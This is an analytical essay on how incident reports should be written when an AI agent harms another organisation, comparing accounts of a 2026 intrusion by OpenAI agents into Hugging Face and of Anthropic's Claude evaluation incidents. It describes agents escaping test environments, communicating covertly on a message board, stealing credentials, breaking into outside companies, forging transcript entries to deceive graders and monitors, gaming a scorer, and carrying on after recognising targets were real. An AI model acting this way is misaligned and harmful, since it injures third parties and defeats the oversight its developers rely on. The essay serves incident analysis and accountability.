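# Who should write the report when an AI developer's system harms another organisation

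## What an incident report is for, and three ways to write it

An incident report explains in writing what went wrong, why, and what will change. AI developers now write these reports about a fairly new kind of event, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by taking actions on computers, with little supervision) does something nobody told it to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) in October 2026, uses the term "control incident" when such behaviour is significant and undermines the restrictions that the operator had placed on the agent. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.) Many such events stay inside the developer's own systems, but sometimes a company that never agreed to take part in a test finds an agent in its servers. The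 developer and the harmed company then each hold part of the evidence, and one of them, or someone else, has to write the report.

In an invented case, Arden, an AI developer, is testing an agent on a long bookkeeping task that the agent can't finish with the files it has. In a shared folder, the agent finds an access key to the servers of Mosswell, a supplier that stores records for Arden and several hundred other customers. It uses the key to copy what it needs and much more. Mosswell's staff notice six days later, and both companies start writing reports that night. Arden's draft begins, "During an internal evaluation, one of our models briefly reached a third party's systems." Mosswell's begins, "An AI agent run by Arden broke into our servers and had access to customer records for six days."

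Both sentences are true, because Arden is counting the forty minutes in which the agent issued commands and Mosswell is counting how long the key kept working.

### What each side knows, and what it fears

Arden has the transcript of the test, including the instructions, every command, and the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked (which may not be the real cause of what it did). It also has the training records, which might explain why the agent looked for a way in instead of giving up. Mosswell has its server logs, and knows which files the agent opened, whose they were and what the clean-up cost. For example, it knows that a file that appears only as a name in Arden's transcript was a client's payroll.

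*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by how much access they have to the system. Those with full access can collect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), its training data and its logs. A company that runs somebody else's model can collect prompts, logs and records of the tools the agent used, but not the model. Outsiders see only outputs and whatever the provider releases. Even the regulator in the paper's worked example starts with little more than that, and Mosswell would be no better able to study the agent. According to the commentary *The Courtesy Regime*, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

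Developers, like any other single actor, cannot see every sign of harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers learn of some harms only because the person affected complains.

Both companies also have reasons to leave things out. Arden fears a lawsuit from Mosswell, questions from regulators, and rivals learning how it trains its models. Mosswell fears that its other customers will leave, or sue, once they learn how long the key went on working. It also doesn't want to publish details of its network that another intruder could use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for six large developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*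 (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum has an obvious interest in that argument, but there is also good evidence for it from companies that suffered break-ins.

That evidence concerns legal privilege, the rule that lets a company keep some material out of court. In US law it has two parts. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to a technical specialist whose help the lawyers need to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A report on a break-in is hard to fit under either, since a company needs to know how the intruder got in whether or not anyone sues. According to a lawyers' guide on JD Supra, courts increasingly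 ask whether the company would have produced much the same report anyway.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others to find out how this affects investigations. They treat the Capital One case as a turning point. After thieves took the data of 100 million of the bank's customers in 2019, its law firm directed the investigation by the security company Mandiant, hoping to keep the results confidential, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. Lawyers concluded that it was safest to have no report, and they often told investigators not to write a final report or any recommendations, especially when the client's security had been poor to begin with. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but the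 tendency is clear enough, and the affected party's account may therefore have as little detail as the developer's.

### Who has the last word on the text

Arden and Mosswell could publish separate accounts, each written and controlled by one company alone. The accounts still count as separate if the companies exchange facts beforehand. The two could instead publish a joint account, a single text whose wording both must accept. The third option is a neutral investigator, a body with no stake in the outcome that gathers the evidence and writes its own conclusions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to do this for significant AI incidents.

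There are also forms between these. The companies could agree on one timeline and then write separate analyses of it. Arden could instead hire an outside firm to investigate, though how neutral that is depends partly on the terms of access, meaning the dates, questions, data, staff and time that Arden allows. It also depends on whether Arden keeps a right of redaction, which would let it shape the report by removing passages before publication.

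An investigator can also use the companies' knowledge without letting them write the report. Transport accident boards work roughly this way, with companies supplying facts and expertise and the board alone writing the conclusions. A company that disagrees may be able to have its objection appended to the final report in its own words. Readers can then see the dispute, which they usually cannot in a joint account, because any sentence that one side rejects is left out.

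Legal privilege makes some of these arrangements harder than others. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers routinely refuse to show written material about a breach to insurers, regulators or the police because they fear it will lose that privilege. For a joint account, they would have to show it to the company most likely to sue.

### Four purposes, and one awkward sentence

People want different things from the report. Engineers want to prevent a repetition. Managers, regulators and sometimes prosecutors want to know who was to blame. Mosswell wants compensation, and the customers whose records the agent copied want an explanation they can follow. The Human Diver's *What is the purpose of an investigation* summarises a similar list by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in which investigators must establish what happened, stop it recurring, decide who acted wrongly, and explain why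 people suffered. Dekker's list leaves out money, which is usually an issue between two companies.

Aviation resolves the conflict in favour of prevention. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the only objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Software companies have a comparable practice, the postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to fix it, its root causes and the follow-up work.

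A root cause is a condition behind the visible failure that will keep causing failures until someone corrects it. The agent got into Mosswell's servers by using a key that nobody had cancelled. It went looking for a key because, let us suppose, its training had rewarded finishing the task by almost any means. How far back the writer traces the causes determines whose problem it is, and a writer who has only Mosswell's logs can trace them only as far as the key.

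Google also makes its postmortems "blameless". It names no person or team as being at fault, and assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. This is reasonable among colleagues, because their employer bears the loss whoever was at fault. The practice may not work between Arden and Mosswell, where a root cause found at one company gives the other grounds for a legal claim.

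An incident report might include the sentence "The agent used an access key that a Mosswell technician had left in a shared folder." This is very useful for prevention, because readers can check their own shared folders. In a dispute over compensation, it gives a reason for Mosswell to bear part of the loss, so Mosswell's lawyers will want it removed. As an explanation to the public, it is slightly misleading because it makes the technician's carelessness sound like the only cause. The technician's colleagues will also know who it was.

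Arden also has an awkward sentence to write: "In two earlier tests the agent had searched for keys, and the team decided to carry on." It would help other developers recognise a warning, but it would also show a plaintiff that Arden knew about the behaviour before the incident.

If the companies publish separately, Arden will include the sentence about the technician and leave out the one about the earlier tests. Mosswell cannot supply the missing sentence because it has never seen the records. If they write jointly, each can remove the sentence that hurts it, and the report may end up with neither. A neutral investigator could include both if the terms of access cover the earlier tests. Real companies may behave better than these two.

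The way an accident is written up can also change what readers propose to do about it. In *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), researchers at Griffith University randomly gave 93 employees of construction companies one of three reports of the same real accident and asked for three corrective actions. The first was the original report, a linear story centred on human error. The second described strengths and weaknesses in how the organisation worked. The third printed each involved person's account word for word, including contradictions. Readers of the original directed 27.55% of their proposed actions at the individuals, compared with 8% for readers of the second version and 5.15% for readers of the third. Only readers of the original proposed punishment, and they did so four times.

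We can't credit the wording alone, because the second and third versions, both written by the study's first author, included background facts missing from the original. The statistical test also treated about 295 proposals as independent, though each reader had supplied roughly three. Still, the third version is the closest the experiment came to publishing separate accounts together, and its readers coped with conflicting stories without looking for someone to punish, though the case concerned a building site and involved no lawyers on either side.

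Nobody has settled which purpose comes first for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems. The Frontier Model Forum would use voluntary sharing for collective learning and formal reports to authorities for oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise separate coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public in their list of ten voluntary practices. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST's own plans give that complaint some support. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, but a supplier in Mosswell's position does not belong to any of those groups.

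Separate channels don't stop a report written for one audience from reaching another. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report of what failed, and when the company knew, is valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident and could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

### Five tests of an account

Google's reviewers check whether a draft postmortem preserves the key data, assesses the full impact, explains the root cause in enough depth, proposes suitable action and reaches the people concerned. They would need to check a few more things when an incident spreads from one company to another. A good account is complete, accurate and prompt, its writers correct any mistakes, and other people can act on it.

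A complete report covers the evidence of both the agent's behaviour and the damage, and it includes figures. In a companion chapter, Google criticises a sample postmortem whose only figure is the duration of the outage, and recommends a well-informed estimate where there is no hard data. Sidhu and colleagues would add the organisational record of who approved the test, which safeguards were in place and what risks the staff had accepted. By this standard, both opening sentences in the invented case are incomplete.

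They pass the accuracy test, which is narrower and covers only whether each statement fits the evidence. The two tests need separate marks because a company can thoroughly mislead readers with true statements. The word "briefly" is a small example.

Speed is partly a legal requirement. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU AI Act's deadlines for notifying authorities of a serious incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. This is a fair objection to a single deadline, but a much weaker one to reporting in stages. Under the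 European Commission's template, the first report needs to give only what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive root causes can wait for the final report.

Whether a report counts as prompt also depends on when you start counting. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. That was quick measured from detection, but the police counted from July and complained of a delay of about two months.

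An account written within days will contain mistakes, so the faster the authors work, the more it matters that they openly correct the published text when new evidence arrives. Fear of lawsuits discourages this, since issuing a correction means admitting that the first version was wrong. A joint account is harder to correct because both companies must agree on the new wording, possibly after one has sued the other.

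The last test is whether an uninvolved third company can do anything differently after reading the report. It can't act on "We have strengthened our safeguards", but it can copy both measures in "We now cancel unused keys after a day, and we halt any test in which the agent searches for one". Hoefer adds that such reports can show evaluators actual behaviour to test for and give insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. Instructions to leave recommendations out of a forensic report damage an account more on this test than on the others. However, a description precise enough to help another supplier close the gap may also help an intruder find it.

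## The Hugging Face intrusion: comparing the published accounts

In July 2026 Hugging Face was in Mosswell's position. It had thousands of records of an intrusion but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI was in Arden's position, except that it did not yet know its agents had left the test. Over the next six weeks the two companies exchanged evidence, but each published and revised its own account and controlled the text. Two outside research groups also published an account in that time.

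### Six weeks of documents

The first published account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had entered the company's live servers through a malicious dataset, taken credentials (passwords and access keys) and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and staff were still working out whether any customer's data was affected. Hugging Face suggested that the unknown model was either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without such restrictions. Neither guess was right, though the company had noticed that the intruder seemed to run on software made for security research.

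The same notice contained advice that only the affected party could have given and that anyone could act on the same day. Hugging Face first sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and urged other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

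On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI explained in its technical report of 26 August how the companies found out they were investigating the same event. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to tests on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software. They saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they examined an outside storage account that the agents had used, found Hugging Face credentials in it and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

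A routine request brought the two halves of the evidence together. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server address, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI sooner.

When OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable unreleased model. It explained that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the test would measure their full ability. It also said that its own security team had discovered the activity. Like Arden's "briefly", this is true but incomplete. The alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the intruder, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to understand what it had found. The announcement ended with thanks from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive.

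In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, the executive director of CSET, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. The same day, 24 July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had seen unusual behaviour by about 9 July, according to a summary by the security company Adversa AI.

Hugging Face's long account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, appeared on 27 July with contributions from OpenAI. Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and much of its evidence came from outside its own servers. The agents had taken over somebody else's cloud computer and worked from there, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting them off. Mosswell, with only its own server logs,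 would have seen much less.

A day later OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. The update named Artifactory as the program through which OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, where Hugging Face had mentioned only a package proxy. OpenAI ran Artifactory so that agents could install software without direct internet access. JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, confirmed the name, and Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

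The cloud computer ran on a platform called Modal, which appeared for a day or so to be another victim. Reuters reported on 28 July that OpenAI's agent had also accessed Modal's systems. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was intact (statement reprinted in Willison, 2026). Hugging Face quietly edited its timeline on 29 July to make the same point, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

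According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face made another correction on 30 July. It cleared the maintainers of ExploitGym, who had played no part in running OpenAI's test. It also explained that an unknown third party had set up the open service and labelled it CyberGym, after a related benchmark that does not normally have such an opening. In August OpenAI still called the service a CyberGym application, without that explanation.

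OpenAI had presented the case as a single escape during a single test until its staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. Willison (2026) wrote out the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It starts in May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave files for one another in Artifactory and used it as a message board. Later that month they also used it to reach the internet. On 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed a flaw, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

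OpenAI published two texts on 26 August, the 37-page technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a third the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what the investigators found while working at OpenAI's offices, under terms that let the company redact non-public information. OpenAI had read and used their findings. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking it was outside their scope, so nobody independent had compared the two accounts before publication.

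### Who held the evidence

| Point | Who held the evidence | Who published first | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Hugging Face from 9 July, OpenAI for everything earlier | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI added events going back to the spring |
| Number of agents | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, 26 August | OpenAI's own report has no figure |
| Motive | OpenAI | OpenAI, 21 July | METR and Redwood gave a different motive |
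| Data reached | Hugging Face, and OpenAI for what the agents brought back | Hugging Face, 16 July | Both companies added detail |
| Route to the internet | OpenAI and JFrog | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July and JFrog confirmed it |
| Modal's role | Modal and its customer | Reuters, quoting Modal, 28 July | Hugging Face corrected its timeline |
| Missed warnings | OpenAI | Reuters, 24 July | OpenAI gave the details in August |
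| Instructions to the agents | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, in summary, 26 August | OpenAI's report omits the wording |

OpenAI held at least part of the evidence on nearly every point, yet other people were often the first to publish.

### When the attack began and ended

Each company dated the start from the earliest evidence it had. Hugging Face's notice mentioned only a weekend. Hugging Face's timeline began at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, with the first action it could recover from the cloud computer. Dubach notes that the company later corrected its wording on duration, because the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days but the activity inside its own servers had lasted only two and a half. OpenAI, which had earlier evidence, dates the agents' first internet connection in this round of tests to just after midnight on 8 July and lists a stray file that agents wrote to Artifactory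 on 20 April.

These dates are consistent, but a reader who had only Hugging Face's timeline would think the trouble started two days before the break-in. They would not know about the two months in which OpenAI might have stopped it.

Another harmless difference concerns when the message board began. OpenAI records the first entry at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that an agent set up the board at about 23:00. They also say that this agent learned to create folders about seven hours before it thought of using folder names as messages. The times seem to differ because OpenAI counted from the first folder and the investigators counted from the first message.

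The companies give conflicting times for the cloud computer. Dubach reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the agents ran their first command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. According to OpenAI, they first ran code there at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. Hugging Face worked from logs it had retrieved from the machine, while OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct the times of individual actions in the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's time is therefore probably more reliable, though the companies may have been timing different events.

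The end of the attack is less clear than Hugging Face's notice suggested. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the intruder out. Wijk and colleagues found another reason for the decline. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, and all eleven main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know which. OpenAI, which was running the test, does not explain the stoppage in either of its August texts.

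Hugging Face's response still mattered, because the remaining agents took database credentials and source code on 12 and 13 July. But the attack had weakened by then, which is relevant to defenders who want to copy the response.

### One agent or seven hundred

Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", in the singular, in the summary of its timeline. This was reasonable because the commands mostly came through one machine, and Hugging Face had at least mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers on which agents run) in its earlier notice. OpenAI wrote of "agents" and a "collective" in its technical report, but didn't say how many agents there were.

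According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant most of them to work alone. About 1,200 found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. To check whether any agents were missing from their roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

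The investigators also found how the agents organised themselves. One agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators had to replace part of the name) handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. When the attack on Hugging Face took off, more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but expected it to help their peers. OpenAI adds that a few refused, and quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

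A developer that reads about one escaped agent will check its sandboxes. If it reads about 700 escaped agents, it will also look for any shared service through which separate tests could communicate. Hugging Face could not have shown the need for that second check from its own evidence. OpenAI did so at Black Hat, so the omission of the number from OpenAI's report matters less than it appears to.

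### What the agents wanted

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it got in. It must do so through one particular weakness, but on some tasks that weakness does not lead to the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

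Hugging Face thought the agents had come to steal the solutions, but called this an inference. OpenAI had said the same with more confidence on 21 July, after investigating the connection for only about a day. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reached the same conclusion from more than 500 files the agents had left in public repositories. From the outside, this was the obvious explanation, because the agents were taking a test and had broken into a place where the answers might be.

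Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, disagree. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by the wrong method. They therefore spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other test runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting their calculated flags.

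OpenAI's two August texts do not quite agree on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI still explains the attack as a search for solutions. In the shorter post, it says that most agents already had the flag, and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

The investigators' version is more convincing, although it has a weakness. They had so many transcripts that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, OpenAI's post supports their main point. They were also right to say "mainly", because some agents did look for answers. OpenAI describes one that searched the computer on Modal in case an earlier run had solved its task.

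Why the agents broke in affects what other companies should do. If they had broken in to get answers, benchmark hosts could have protected themselves by guarding the answers better. When agents break into a company to fool a check that doesn't exist, the fix is mostly up to the developer, who has to remove impossible tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

### What they reached

Hugging Face had the best evidence of what the agents did on its servers. In its July timeline, it reported that they had opened customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected with the two benchmarks, along with some records of searches. A hurried reader could miss Hugging Face's other findings, which Dubach collects. The agents had also got into an internal database, live server clusters and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls had blocked 84 attempts on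 its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents did open a file of secrets that held 136 keys.

OpenAI could see what the agents had brought back, and in August it reported that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private benchmark file, and obtained credentials for the company's internal network and staff messaging. One agent had altered a private repository and proposed a code change that never reached the live product. This agrees with Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised change had reached the software it ships. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in, so their report is little help as a check here.

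Most of these details fill gaps without contradicting anything. The exception is Hugging Face's count of five datasets, which an outsider cannot confirm because OpenAI never says how the data it describes relates to those five. OpenAI describes two private benchmark files and rows copied from private datasets, and says agents put some of those rows into a public dataset. A customer needs someone to match the two lists to find out whether the agents took its data. The companies could have published a single list of affected data without agreeing on anything else.

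### Causes and missed warnings inside OpenAI

Only OpenAI could investigate why its agents behaved as they did. It found that training had sometimes rewarded them for breaking out of their limits. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI reports that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the internal model that led the attack. Hugging Face could not have found this root cause in its logs. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it in a published report, because the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

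The account of the missed warnings also comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own investigation. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. Staff took it offline, told JFrog about the flaw the next day and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. The leaders who handled the July incident did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant.

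Here OpenAI published the kind of sentence that Arden's lawyers would have wanted to remove. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't always keep an admission out of a report, although OpenAI was under some outside pressure, since Reuters had already reported that it saw signs of trouble early. Willison's list of events from the Black Hat talk includes the July outage but leaves out the internal team's observation in May and the alarm in June.

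The wording of OpenAI's two August texts also differs in a way that could matter legally. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the post says they "should have".

An engineer at another developer would probably care more about why the staff on call in June thought the test could continue, which OpenAI doesn't explain. OpenAI does claim that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood, and Wijk and colleagues had no remit to assess safeguards.

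### Where the accounts still conflict

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. Both accounts quote the same line of the agent's reasoning, so they clearly describe the same discovery. Wijk and colleagues may have seen only part of it, or the two accounts may define a working credential differently. The number matters to the people whose accounts the agents could use.

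The conflict over altered records is more serious. Agents trying to fool the scorer learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, all apparently small tests of the technique. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they are. Any account of what the agents did depends heavily on these records, so readers need to know which ones the agents could alter.

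OpenAI's report left out the prompt that told the agents what to do, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini asked OpenAI about the omission and got no reply. Wijk and colleagues only summarise the prompt. It told each agent to use only the intended weakness, and said that the agent would fail if it got in any other way. OpenAI had therefore apparently warned the agents about a check that it did not carry out. The investigators trace the agents' fear of the scorer to the ExploitGym paper, but the prompt may have contributed to it. With the exact wording, other developers could judge whether their own test instructions might have the same effect.

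The published accounts record a lot of cooperation between the companies. Neither of OpenAI's August texts mentions a claim, compensation or a settlement. Schneier has asked why the US authorities aren't prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but that would be up to prosecutors, not Hugging Face.

Delangue's thanks are weak evidence that Hugging Face accepts OpenAI's version, because he gave them on 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI revealed how many warnings it had missed. Hugging Face also had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which is one of its customers and, after the incident, gave it access to advanced models for defending its systems. The two companies could also have settled any claim for damages in private.

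## Incidents described only by the developer or its contractor

Hugging Face could challenge OpenAI's version of events because it had its own logs and engineers to read them. In several other incidents in 2026, the affected organisations published nothing, and some did not know that anything had happened.

### Three organisations without names

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began looking for incidents of its own on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and in six of them Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations.

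All six runs were exercises in which Claude had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke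 into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and named none of them in the report. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third. Later in the report, when comparing its case with OpenAI's, Anthropic wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", without limiting this to the two it had reached. The slip is small, but journalists could not check it because they did not know which organisations to ask.

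Without Anthropic's review, the victims might never have found out. The report contained advice that other developers could use, such as testing every route to the internet before an exercise and telling the model which systems it may attack. Anthropic also admitted that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

Anthropic's explanation of the cause was more doubtful. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test; in an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. Other developers should check their network settings if the harness was at fault, but if the model was at fault, they have to worry about it wherever it runs.

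### What changed in September

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that revised the July account in several ways.

| Point | July report | September assessment | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs | Anthropic found transcripts it had missed while collecting material for METR |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 | The same transcripts |
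| Extent of the search | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts | The discovery of the fourth incident |
| Explanation | Mainly the test setup | Also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models | Closer reading and new experiments |
| Why the research model stopped | It realised the target was real | The same, but perhaps by luck | Replays in which it usually carried on |
| Damage at the first company | Credentials taken, database opened | User data downloaded in bulk, records deleted | A fuller assessment of the incidents |

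The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The AI agents Anthropic used for its first search had overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the batch while compiling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. METR's involvement therefore improved Anthropic's account before METR had published any findings.

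For the wider search, Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation. A search in which Claude reads Claude's transcripts could miss incidents in a similar way.

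The change of explanation matters most for other developers. In July, Anthropic took Claude's written reasoning more or less at face value. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that it believed this. For the September assessment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run.

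The researchers also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and reran the model from there. With hints that the network was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took the next step outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the hints. It abandoned its original route only when a line of output stated explicitly that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

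These experiments are limited because the replays started partway through an attack and other models graded many of the results, but they are still much better evidence than the model's own statements. Anthropic conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", and said it made the mistake because it wanted to publish quickly.

In July Anthropic called the loss of credentials and access to the first company's database the most serious impact it had found, and did not mention any deletion. The September overview adds that Opus 4.7 deleted records, but this is easy to miss because the overview refers readers to the July report for a more complete description. The affected company presumably knows what it lost, and might have pointed out the deletion in August if there had been a public exchange.

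On 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic asking it to publish its logs and a timeline of each incident. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. Casar asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen odd network traffic before 23 July. Casar also objected that no outsider could test Anthropic's assurance about its normal safeguards while the company withheld the logs.

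The September assessment addressed some of this. It included the fourth incident, the results of the experiments and the transcript of the package attack, which Anthropic had promised in July to release within a week. Anthropic had also tested the assurance and found that one set of its released safeguards would have blocked all three original incidents, and another would have blocked two. The letters may have had some influence, but Anthropic was already preparing material for METR and had described follow-up experiments in its August reply.

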